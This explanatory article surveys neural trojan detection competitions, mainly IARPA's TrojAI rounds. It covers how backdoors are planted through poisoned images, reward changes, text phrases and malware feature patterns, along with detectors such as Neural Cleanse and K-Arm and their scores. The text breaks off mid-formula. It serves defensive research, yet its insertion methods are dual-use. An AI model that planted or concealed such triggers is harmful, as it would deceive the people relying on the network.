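# Neural trojan detection competitions and their measured detection rates

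## What a trojaned network is and how a detector is scored

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works normally. The danger arises because many organisations use networks they did not train. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so they pay an outside company to do it, or download a network that a stranger has trained and adapt it to their own task. Either way, they receive millions of numerical weights and know little about the training data. Since 2020, public competitions have invited researchers to write detectors, which are programs that examine a network and estimate how likely it is to contain a trojan.

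The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI program with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as evaluator. A group of academic researchers organised the Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. In both, the organisers planted the trojans themselves, so they knew which networks had them and could count a detector's hits and misses. No such record exists for networks collected from the internet.

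### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a trojan in a network that locates and classifies American road signs in photographs taken from a car. NIST still uses this example to introduce the subject. The training set had 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and relabelled the copies "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original and altered images together.

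The yellow square is the trigger. The speed-limit sign is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives that answer, here 90.3% of the stop signs that carried the square. In separate networks, the researchers used a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, with ASRs of 94.2% and 93.7%. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. NIST notes on its page of TrojAI resources that an attacker could use a sticky note to make a self-driving car run a stop sign.

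Training treats the altered images like any others, adjusting the weights to reduce the total error over all pairs of image and label. On the poisoned set, a network that classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign has a lower error than one that ignores the square. The architecture stays the same, but some of the weights come to serve as a recogniser for the trigger. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in the corner as the trigger, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that had specialised in recognising it. In a road-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

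According to *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), the attacker needs "just a few additional examples" of altered images, though how few depends on the task. The attack on the digit classifier worked when altered images made up 10% of the training data, and a larger share raised the success rate but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, cites later attacks that succeeded with 1% of the training data poisoned and, in some settings, with 0.005%. Poisoning the data is the most common insertion method in the published literature, but an attacker who has a finished network can also fine-tune it on poisoned examples or edit its weights directly.

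A buyer would normally check the sign network by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training and comparing the result with a target. The trojaned network passes this test, with an average accuracy on clean images of 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network. The test doesn't trigger the planted behaviour because the buyer doesn't know about the yellow square and so has no reason to include it. Accuracy on speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, partly offset in the average by a gain on warning signs, but a buyer who doesn't have the honest network can't make these comparisons. Across 90 digit networks, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some networks it fell. IARPA's *TrojAI* page explains that attackers also want the trigger to be rare in ordinary data, because a trigger that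 turned up often would harm the network's everyday performance and make its users suspicious.

Adapting a trojaned network to a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network that recognized American traffic signs, replaced its last layers, and retrained them on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, a yellow square. After the same retraining, a network without the trojan lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on signs with the trigger.

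Other faults can look like a trojan from outside, which makes the definition harder to apply. A badly trained network may consistently confuse two classes without any attacker. A sound network may also have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to cause an error, and a patch that an attacker finds this way can act much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe both as confounders throughout TrojAI. The test team trained its networks to be as accurate and as robust against adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but competitors still had to filter out false alarms, which were often ordinary misclassifications.

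### What a detector receives and what it returns

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) define the task formally in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. A competitor receives a collection of pairs (f, y), where f is a trained network and y is 1 if the network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The competitor uses these pairs to build a detector that predicts y for unseen networks. The detector may also use clean examples of the data the network normally handles, but it never receives inputs containing the trigger, because only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

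NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents TrojAI's first full round, in which each network came as a model file with 100 clean example images from each of its five classes. Competitors had 1,000 such networks to learn from, half of them poisoned, and were told which. For each test network, the detector had to estimate the probability that the network contained a trojan.

Mazeika and colleagues call this model-level detection. Two other kinds of defence look for evidence of a trojan in the training data or in the inputs. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples, such as stop signs with the wrong label. The buyer of a finished network seldom has that data, and TrojAI left this approach largely outside its scope. Input-level detection runs alongside a network in use and tries to flag triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP, for example, superimposes other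 images on each incoming one and measures how much the network's answer varies, on the assumption that a trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. A model-level detector has to produce its answer before anyone deploys the network, and so before an attacker uses the trigger on it.

Most detectors in the competitions follow one of three approaches. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave the way a trojan trigger would. Weight analysis computes features of the network's parameters and checks them for anomalies, without running the network on any input. A meta-network is a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned networks to tell the two apart.

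### Cross-entropy and AUROC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For N networks, with y the truth about each (1 for trojaned, 0 for clean) and p the probability that the detector returned, it is

CE = −(1/N) × Σ ( y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) )

One of the two terms is zero for each network, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that is always certain and right scores 0, and one that returns 0.5 for every network scores ln 2, about 0.693.

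AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the scores. The curve plots the share of trojaned networks that a detector catches against the share of clean networks that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals a simple count over all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network:

AUROC = (pairs in which the trojaned network scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

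The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a detector scores three trojaned networks 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean networks 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned network has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The cross-entropy penalties are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.916 for the trojaned networks and 0.916, 0.357 and 0.105 for the clean ones. Their sum is 2.62, so the average is about 0.44.

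The detector in the example ranks networks well but would still have failed the first round of TrojAI. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the success criterion for that round was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, which is half the score of a detector that always returns 0.5. To meet it, a detector has to assign the correct answer a geometric mean probability of about 0.71, and the one in the example manages about 0.65. NIST took five submissions that had met the criterion on the test set and ran them on a further holdout set. Two of them failed in the same way, with AUROCs of about 0.89 but cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.41. Both missed the criterion by less than the 95% confidence interval on their scores, which NIST gave as 0.12 to 0.13.

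Much of the gap between the two measures comes from how confident a detector's answers are. The table below keeps the six networks in the same order and changes only the numbers assigned to them.

| Truth | Original scores | Extreme scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojaned | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| trojaned | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| clean | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| trojaned | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
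| clean | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| clean | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **AUROC** | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **Cross-entropy** | 0.44 | 1.31 | 0.25 |

The extreme scores do far worse than constant guessing, although they rank the networks exactly as before, and two confident errors account for nearly all of the penalty. The recalibrated scores pass TrojAI's bar comfortably because the detector is bold where it is right and close to 0.5 on the two networks it confuses. (Here the adjustment uses hindsight. A competitor would have to learn it from the training networks.)

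The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident. A detector that gives a clean network a 0.9 probability of being trojaned receives a penalty of 2.3. The penalty is 4.6 at 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at exactly 1 unless the scoring software caps it. In a test set of 100 networks, the size NIST used in the first round, a single error at 0.999 adds 0.069 to the average penalty, a fifth of the allowed average. Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers its penalty by only about 0.1.

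Teams soon responded by clipping, which means replacing every probability above a ceiling or below a floor with that limit. A team that lowers its most confident answers from 0.999 to 0.9 adds 0.104 to its loss on each correct one and subtracts 4.6 on each wrong one, so its score improves if more than about one in 45 of those answers is wrong. The teams' quick adoption of clipping suggests that early detectors made confident mistakes more often than that. Clipping can improve a detector's place on a leaderboard without making it better at telling trojaned networks from clean ones.

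### Why TrojAI changed its measure

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI eventually switched its primary measure from cross-entropy to AUROC mainly because of poor calibration. The early detectors were reasonably accurate, in that a threshold of 0.5 often classified a network correctly, but their probabilities were unreliable. For example, the share of trojaned networks among those scored 0.9 was not 90%. Performer teams, the research groups under contract to the program, spent significant time adjusting their outputs to improve their cross-entropy. The switch to AUROC was meant to make the ranking reflect how well a detector separates trojaned networks from clean ones.

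AUROC and cross-entropy can rank the same entries differently. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on one competitor's detector, reproduces the Round 0 leaderboard as it stood on 10 June 2020. A submission from the team UCF-XR had a better AUROC than one from the team IceTorch (0.9575 against 0.9320) but a worse cross-entropy (0.3149 against 0.2891). UCF-XR's detector was therefore better at ordering the networks, while IceTorch's assigned better probabilities.

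AUROC seems better than the older measure, cross-entropy, for comparing detection methods. Cross-entropy also rewards calibration, which depends on the mix of networks a detector learned from. In TrojAI about half of the networks contained a trojan, so a probability that is well calibrated there would be far too high in a collection where almost none do. That calibration would not carry over unchanged to the uses the program had in mind. There is still a case for cross-entropy, because someone deciding whether to install a particular network needs a well-calibrated probability. AUROC does not measure calibration or account for how rare trojans may be among the networks people actually use. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both measures and calls cross-entropy the strictly harder test, since it captures calibration as well as accuracy.

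The change makes rounds harder to compare, because a figure from 2020 may be a cross-entropy, for which lower is better, and one from a later round may be an AUROC, for which higher is better. The 2022 challenge used AUROC for its detection track, so its results are easier to compare with TrojAI's later ones, although the networks and trojans were different. In its documentation, NIST describes the cross-entropy scores as indicative only of a detector's performance on the specific dataset it faced, not of its general quality.

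## IARPA's TrojAI program and its image classification rounds

IARPA presented TrojAI to possible contractors on 26 February 2019, published its call for proposals on 2 May and started the work in 2020. IARPA lists four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. University teams worked under them, including those at Purdue and Indiana University Bloomington, which entered many of the image rounds. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory shared the testing with NIST.

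In 2022 IARPA extended the program into a second phase, which covered more kinds of network and added mitigation, meaning the removal of a trojan while keeping the network useful. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, said the teams had produced a little over 150 publications in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report followed in January 2026.

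Over those years the test team built 19,264 networks in 27 sets and planted trojans in roughly half of them. Some of the malware detection and game-playing networks have only a few small layers, while the largest networks are language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The five image classification rounds account for 6,479 networks, about a third. Reese and colleagues also count 28,235 unreleased networks, which either missed the accuracy needed for release or were surplus.

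### How a submission was tested

Each round had up to three sets of networks. NIST published the training set with the answers so that teams could develop detectors on it. It kept the test and holdout sets on its own machines.

To enter, a team packaged its detector in a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive. A NIST program checked for new entries about every ten minutes, copied each container into an isolated virtual machine, and ran it there. The virtual machine had no network connection, so the detector could not use the internet or send out the hidden networks. NIST then posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and the team had to wait before submitting again.

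Teams submitted their detectors in containers, and NIST ran them on the test networks. The test team decided against sending the networks to the teams because researchers could then have studied difficult ones by hand, and the program wanted detectors that work without supervision. This made the work harder for the teams, since researchers often have to restart their code or fix crashes themselves. NIST therefore provided a practice server with a few training networks, where teams could debug a container before the real run. Official entries also had to follow a fixed interface that let NIST run the detector on a single network or retrain it on a new collection.

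NIST ran every entry on the test set and the best ones on the holdout set as well. The holdout set guards against overfitting to the test set, whether deliberate or not. Each submission returns a score, so a team that submits often can keep any change that raises it, including changes that help only on those few hundred test networks. A detector tuned to the test networks in this way would do worse on the holdout networks.

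### What changed from June 2020 to September 2022

The test team made the early image sets by placing a foreground object, such as a traffic sign, on a background, such as a street photograph. They added a trigger to some of the images and changed the labels of those images. The trigger could be on the foreground object or in the background. The rounds differed mainly in what a trigger could look like and when it worked.

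| Round | Networks: training / test / holdout | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | Coloured polygons as triggers |
| August 2020 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | Colour filters over the whole image |
| December 2020 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | Training against adversarial examples |
| February 2021 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | Up to two triggers per network, some tied to a place or colour |
| September 2022 | 288 / 216 / 216 | Up to four triggers per network, newer architectures |

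A polygon trigger is compact, so a detector can look for a small region of the image that has an outsized effect on the classification. The colour filters, which the test team called Instagram triggers, have no such region. A sepia tone, for example, alters every pixel slightly.

The simplest triggers are global and send images of any class to the target class. The program also used class-conditional triggers, which work on only one source class. A polygon might make the network label class 2 images as class 3 but have no effect on class 5 images. To train this behaviour, the test team also pasted the polygon on images of other classes and left their labels correct. A network that reacted to the polygon on every class would get those images wrong in training, so it had to learn the combination of polygon and source class. A detector misses such a trigger if it tests it only on images of other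 classes.

A spatial trigger works only in a certain position, such as the bottom left of the sign, and a spectral trigger works only in a certain colour, so a red polygon causes the error and a blue one doesn't. A single network could also hold several triggers with different source and target classes, or two triggers that send the same class to different targets. The test team limited each network to four triggers because more would have raised the risk of accidental misclassifications. Reese told SIGNAL Media that some of the program's models had attack success rates of 90–95%.

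Training the networks against adversarial examples probably helped the detectors, because it leaves fewer patches that act like triggers without having been planted. Purdue researchers found that such patches commonly caused false alarms in the August 2020 round, whose networks lacked this training.

The insertion method also changed during the program. In the early rounds, the test team trained each network from a different random starting point, so even two clean networks had very different weights. Later, it inserted trojans into already trained networks, which changed the weights only a little. According to Reese and colleagues, this made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis, because the clean networks were more alike.

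### How trigger inversion finds a planted trigger

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. It tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger without having seen it. For example, a small yellow square may be enough to make a trojaned road-sign network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while a clean network usually needs a much larger change to the picture. A detector can therefore search for the smallest change that pushes images into each class and check whether one class is suspiciously easy to reach.

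Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard version of this search. It takes a set of clean images and one class t, and it adjusts two things. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which says how far to cover that pixel. The pattern Δ holds the colours that go there. For a clean image x, the altered image is

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

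Loss(m, Δ) = Σ ℓ(t, f(A(x))) + λ · |m|

The sum runs over the clean images. The term ℓ(t, f(A(x))) is the network's classification error if t were the right answer, so it is small when the network assigns the altered images to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The number λ sets the penalty for covering a pixel. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image completely with a new speed-limit sign.

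The search uses the same kind of optimisation that trains a network, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The detector runs the altured images through the network and calculates whether slightly increasing each number in m and Δ would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Neural Cleanse raises λ while the pattern still converts nearly all the images and lowers it when the pattern starts to fail, to make the mask as small as possible.

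The detector repeats the search for every class and is left with one mask size per class. It then needs a rule for when a mask is too small. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the sizes and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

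Suppose a network has seven classes, and the masks measure 96, 104, 100, 31, 109, 92 and 101. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 4, 4, 0, 69, 9, 8 and 1, and their own median is 4, which gives a scale of 1.4826 × 4, or 5.93. The class with a mask of 31 gets an index of 69/5.93, about 11.6, and the detector flags it. The largest index among the other classes is about 1.5.

Median-based measures suit this test because a single extreme value hardly moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of 31 would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation, which would make that mask somewhat harder to flag as an outlier. The test still assumes that most classes are clean. Several triggers with different targets could produce several small masks, and each would then stand out less.

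The later rounds also challenged other assumptions. A colour filter covers the whole picture, so the mask that reproduces it is large. A class-conditional trigger works only on images from particular classes, so the detector has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. A network with 5 classes has 20 such pairs, and one with 120 classes, about the largest in the September 2022 training set, has 14,280. Each search takes many passes through the network.

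Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) looks for trojans by testing individual neurons. It runs clean images through the network, sets the output of one neuron at a time to different values and records how the final answer changes. In a clean network, no single neuron should be able to push many different images into the same class. If one can, ABS optimises an input pattern that activates that neuron and tests the pattern on clean images. A pattern that reliably changes the network's answer counts as evidence of a trojan. This limits the pattern search to suspicious neurons, but finding them takes a lot of computation in a large network because there are so many neurons to test.

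### K-Arm and the refinements that followed

K-Arm, from the Purdue group, aims to reduce the computation needed to search every class. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. In K-Arm, each possible target class is a machine, and each play is a short burst of optimisation. The method favours classes whose inverted trigger is already small or is shrinking fast, because a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. It also sometimes picks a class at random, so a class that starts badly still gets more chances.

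Two TrojAI networks show why the rate at which a trigger shrinks matters. In one, the true target class had the smallest trigger after the first round of optimisation. In the other, its trigger was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round, so selecting classes only by current trigger size would probably have ruled it out. K-Arm kept optimising that class and eventually exposed the trojan. The Purdue team reports that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse and was slightly more accurate.

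Ex-Ray, also from Purdue, deals with natural triggers, trigger-like features that a network acquired in ordinary training. It takes a candidate trigger from another detector and asks whether it merely imitates the normal difference between two classes. It does this in three steps, here for a trigger that sends stop signs to the speed-limit class:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two classes. If the detector swaps the activations of these neurons between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, the network's answers swap as well.
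2. It finds the corresponding set for plain stop signs and stop signs with the candidate trigger.
3. It compares the two sets. A large overlap means that the trigger works by adding ordinary speed-limit features, and Ex-Ray discards it as natural. A small overlap means that the network responds to something else, which points to a planted trigger.

The team reports that this filter improved accuracy by 17–41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2–15% for an SRI scanner.

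FeatureRE and UNICORN extend the search to triggers that are not patches. FeatureRE uses the observation that a network's internal features for inputs with the trigger tend to lie on a common plane, in directions that ordinary features don't use. It searches for an input change that produces such a plane, so it can recover style changes as well as patches. UNICORN optimises a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the image together. The transformation can move the image into another representation, such as its frequencies, where a change spread over all the pixels may become compact. The triggers UNICORN inverted had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.6%. The results for both methods come from standard image datasets and published attacks, so they don't translate into a score for any TrojAI round.

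SRI's TopoTrigger still searches for patch triggers but uses a different loss. Plain optimisation often produces scattered pixels that fool the network but do not resemble a real patch. TopoTrigger therefore penalises the number of disconnected pieces and adds a term that forces repeated searches to produce different candidates. It then measures each candidate's shape, colour and effect, and passes these features to a small classifier trained on TrojAI's labelled networks to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. The team tested it on the June 2020 and February 2021 rounds. The classifier's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

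TopoTrigger relies heavily on the labelled training set. Its final classifier must be trained on many networks trojaned in a similar way, which competitors had and an ordinary buyer would not. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, can judge a single network using only some clean images.

The teams described these methods themselves, and most of the gains are measured against baselines that they chose and ran.

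### Scores in the image rounds

Reese and colleagues list the results three teams obtained with trigger inversion. Each cell gives AUROC first and cross-entropy second, and a dash means the list has no entry.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
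| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

Purdue's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 through four rounds. Its cross-entropy was also below 0.3465, the threshold for beating a round, in all four. To maintain these scores, the team had to keep changing its detector as the triggers became more varied. It had a new set of labelled networks to learn from in each round, and detectors from one round often did much worse on the networks of another.

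Indiana's August 2020 entry was badly calibrated. Its AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 is nearly nine times that of a detector that outputs 0.5 for every network. The entry must have produced near-certain wrong predictions for a large share of the networks.

A later analysis by the test team averaged results over several detectors per team. For February 2021, it covered ten detectors from the Purdue group, entered as Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, with an average AUROC of 0.902 and cross-entropy of 0.326, and four from SRI, entered as TrinitySRITrojAI, with averages of 0.912 and 0.368. The analysis included only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUROC of at least 0.85 and answers for more than half of the networks. No other team had a detector that qualified, so the averages reflect only the good entries of the two best teams and are a poor guide to the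 field as a whole.

For September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams met the same thresholds, with an average AUROC of 0.924 and an average cross-entropy of 0.361. PL-GIFT was the strongest team, and its 19 detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.959 and a cross-entropy of 0.260. Nine detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers averaged 0.905 and 0.365. More teams had therefore reached a good standard, although the networks differed between rounds and a team could raise the detector count with many similar versions of one detector.

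The test team also extended its image pipeline to object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each box. A trigger can make a box disappear, add a false one, move one or change a box's label. In one example, a network finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with the trigger patch on it.

Inversion takes much more computation here, because a picture contains many boxes and the search must also determine which of them the trigger should affect. In the August 2022 round a detector had ten minutes per network, while existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It then optimises a trigger against all boxes for a few steps and continues only with the boxes whose confidence in the target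 class has risen most. It also restricts the trigger to polygon shapes, because these networks often responded only to a precise patch.

ODSCAN reached an AUROC of 0.951 in August 2022, just behind a version customised by the same group. In the February 2023 round, which used a wider range of datasets and architectures, it scored 0.926 and led the runner-up by 21.4%. Purdue's researchers attribute part of the difference to the earlier round's use of only two architectures and one dataset, which suited detectors that learn from labelled networks.

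### Training, test and holdout scores

A detector trained on labelled networks may memorise them. The test team checked for this in the February 2021 round by running submissions on all three sets and plotting cross-entropy over time.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first submission did poorly on the training, test and holdout networks. The next three did very well on the training networks but poorly on the test and holdout networks, which is the usual sign of memorisation. The fifth scored worse on the training networks but better on the test and holdout networks, and it met the round's target. Small improvements followed, and then three much worse entries, which the test team thinks may have been experiments with new techniques once the target was met.

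SRI's main team progressed similarly. Its first entry did barely better than answering 0.5 every time, and later ones improved steadily. The last one did better than its predecessor on the test and holdout networks but worse on the training networks. A separate SRI entry, TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU, made many submissions but never came close to the target.

In these examples, training scores were often better than test scores, but test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. This suggests that the teams overfitted somewhat to the training networks, but apparently not to the hidden test set through repeated submissions. The round's leaderboard scores are therefore more believable as estimates of performance on new networks built in the same way. Because the holdout networks were built by the same process, the published comparison can't show how well a detector would work on networks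 built differently, and it covers only a few teams in a single round.

### Which networks were harder to judge

The average scores don't show whether detectors fail at random or on particular kinds of network. The test team could check for this because it had recorded dozens of properties of each network it built, such as the number of classes, the architecture and the share of training images with the trigger.

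For each selected detector, the team trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict from these properties whether the detector would classify a network correctly. It then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that contributed to it, to get an average shift in accuracy for each property. The trees matched the detectors' record closely, with an F1 score of 95% for February 2021. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. This score is less reassuring than it seems, because the team set no limit on the depth of the trees and scored them on data that included the networks used to train them.

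In February 2021 the choice of architecture shifted accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points and the background images by 0.9, so neither mattered much. Other properties had larger effects:

- The share of training images that carried the trigger shifted accuracy by 8.4 points on average.
- Whether a network had a single trigger shifted accuracy by 8.1 points for the Purdue detectors.
- The number of classes shifted accuracy by 5.4 points. The Purdue detectors were more sensitive to networks with few classes and SRI's to networks with many, so this probably reflects the methods more than the networks.
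- The number of training epochs, or passes through the training data, shifted accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Networks that learned quickly were harder to judge.

The direction of the largest effect is unclear because Reese and colleagues contradict themselves. In their detailed discussion, they write that detection gets harder as the trigger appears in more of the training images, but in their conclusion on the same round, they list low shares of triggered images among the difficult cases.

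The September 2022 round is better evidence because the test team balanced the networks' properties more carefully when building them. Detectors were more than 20% less accurate on trojaned networks that had no colour-filter trigger. The filters had been introduced to challenge methods that look for compact patches, but two years later the patches were harder to detect. The test team thinks this is because a change to the whole image is easier to detect than a subtle local one.

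In this round, some teams' accuracy depended on network architecture. Indiana's detectors were right on 95% of the ResNet50 networks (an older, widely used design), 77% of the vision transformers (a newer type), and 67% of the MobileNet v2 networks (a compact design for phones). The number of triggers and the use of adversarial training changed accuracy by 2 percentage points or less.

The two rounds also differed in how accuracy related to detection. In February 2021, trojaned networks that were less accurate on triggered images were harder to detect, but in September 2022, networks with higher accuracy were harder. Detectors, architectures and the balance of the data had all changed in the 18 months between the rounds. The test team tried to separate these causes by running the old detectors on the new networks, but an update to the PyTorch software library prevented the detectors from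 loading them. The same reversal occurred in the object detection rounds, where networks that found objects less precisely were harder to judge in August 2022 and networks that found them more precisely were harder in February 2023.

Detectors were repeatedly more accurate on networks with more classes. In September 2022 they correctly classified 76.2% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 86.9% of those with more. In February 2023 they correctly classified 73.0% of object detection networks with fewer than six classes and 83.2% of the rest. A plausible reason is that trigger inversion relies on a test for outliers, which is harder when there are fewer clean classes to compare with, though not all the selected detectors worked this way.

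The evidence for this pattern is also weaker than the published margins suggest. The 76.2% figure has a margin of 1.58 points, which is what the standard formula gives for about 2,800 independent classifications. But all 96 detectors classified every network, so these classifications cover only about 29 networks. Detectors from the same team tend to make the same errors, so the true uncertainty is considerably larger.

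## TrojAI's later rounds: language, reinforcement learning, malware and large language models

After the image round of February 2021, the test team moved on to networks that read text, steer simulated robots or screen files for malware, and in 2024 to large language models (LLMs). IARPA wanted to see whether methods that worked in one field would work in another, and often they didn't. Reese and colleagues report that the general technique usually carried over, but that each new field required significant work from the teams because the data and the networks differ so much.

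### Triggers in text, simulated robots and files

The text rounds of 2021 covered three tasks. A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. A named entity recogniser marks the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. An extractive question answerer picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. In all three, the trigger is a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. If an attacker chose the phrase "by the old harbour", a trojaned sentiment classifier would label "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as negative, but as positive if the review began with "By the old harbour".

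The test team used both meaningless phrases and common idioms as triggers. A string of random words rarely appears by accident, but a person reading the input is likely to notice it. An idiom is less noticeable, but ordinary users may type it and set off the trojan. The program never tried a text equivalent of the colour filter, which would change the whole passage instead of adding to it.

In the object detection rounds, the trojan may remove a detection instead of changing it, as with the patch that makes a network miss one zebra in a herd. Some triggers affect only the object that carries them, while others can sit in the background and affect every bounding box of a given class. In one street scene, the test team put the patch in the middle of a roundabout.

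Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set to poison. An agent acts in a simulated world, receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns the most, so the test team planted trojans by changing the rewards. In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square and dies if it steps on a lava square. If it reaches the goal at step t, out of at most T steps, it earns

R = 1 − 0.9 × t/T

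and otherwise it earns nothing. In a share of the training episodes, the test team added the trigger and paid the agent for walking into the lava instead. The trained agent crosses safely until it sees the trigger.

The first LavaWorld trigger changed the numbers that describe the agent's view, so an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network to use it. The test team therefore made a second version, with randomly placed lava, in which the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. Such a cross rarely occurs naturally. In a third environment, the trigger is a pattern of wall colours that the agent has to remember, because the pattern is out of sight by the time the agent chooses which way to turn.

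The most realistic of these environments has a car-like robot that drives to a green target and avoids a red obstacle. A simulated lidar gives it the direction and distance of each object. Other objects normally wander at random. If they flank the robot or follow close behind it, the trojan activates and the robot drives toward the obstacle. An attacker could activate the trojan by moving vehicles, without touching the robot.

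The malware rounds began in December 2022 with small networks that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. Their input is 135 measurements of each file, such as the number of pages and of JavaScript objects. The test team found the measurements that most influenced a clean network's output and chose 3 to 30 of them. It set these to values that were either very common or very rare in the data, and gave this pattern to some of the harmless training files, leaving all the labels correct. The network learned to associate the pattern with harmless files, so an attacker could get malware classified as harmless by giving it the same pattern. The test team kept only patterns that a real PDF could have.

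Later malware rounds used Android apps and botnet traffic, the messages that hijacked computers exchange with whoever controls them. In the traffic round, each neural network received the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 greyscale image. The trigger had to be in the content of the messages, because changing the headers could have made the messages invalid.

According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some of the networks the test team held back had missed the required attack success rate, so the scores below come mostly from trojans that worked well.

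### Trigger inversion with words

Trigger inversion for images changes pixels gradually, but words can't be changed this way. Purdue's PICCOLO instead represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the usual optimisation can adjust gradually. This seldom recovers the exact trigger, but it gives a set of likely words. PICCOLO then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them.

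DBS, also from Purdue, tries to recover actual words. It gives each word i an adjustable score z and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

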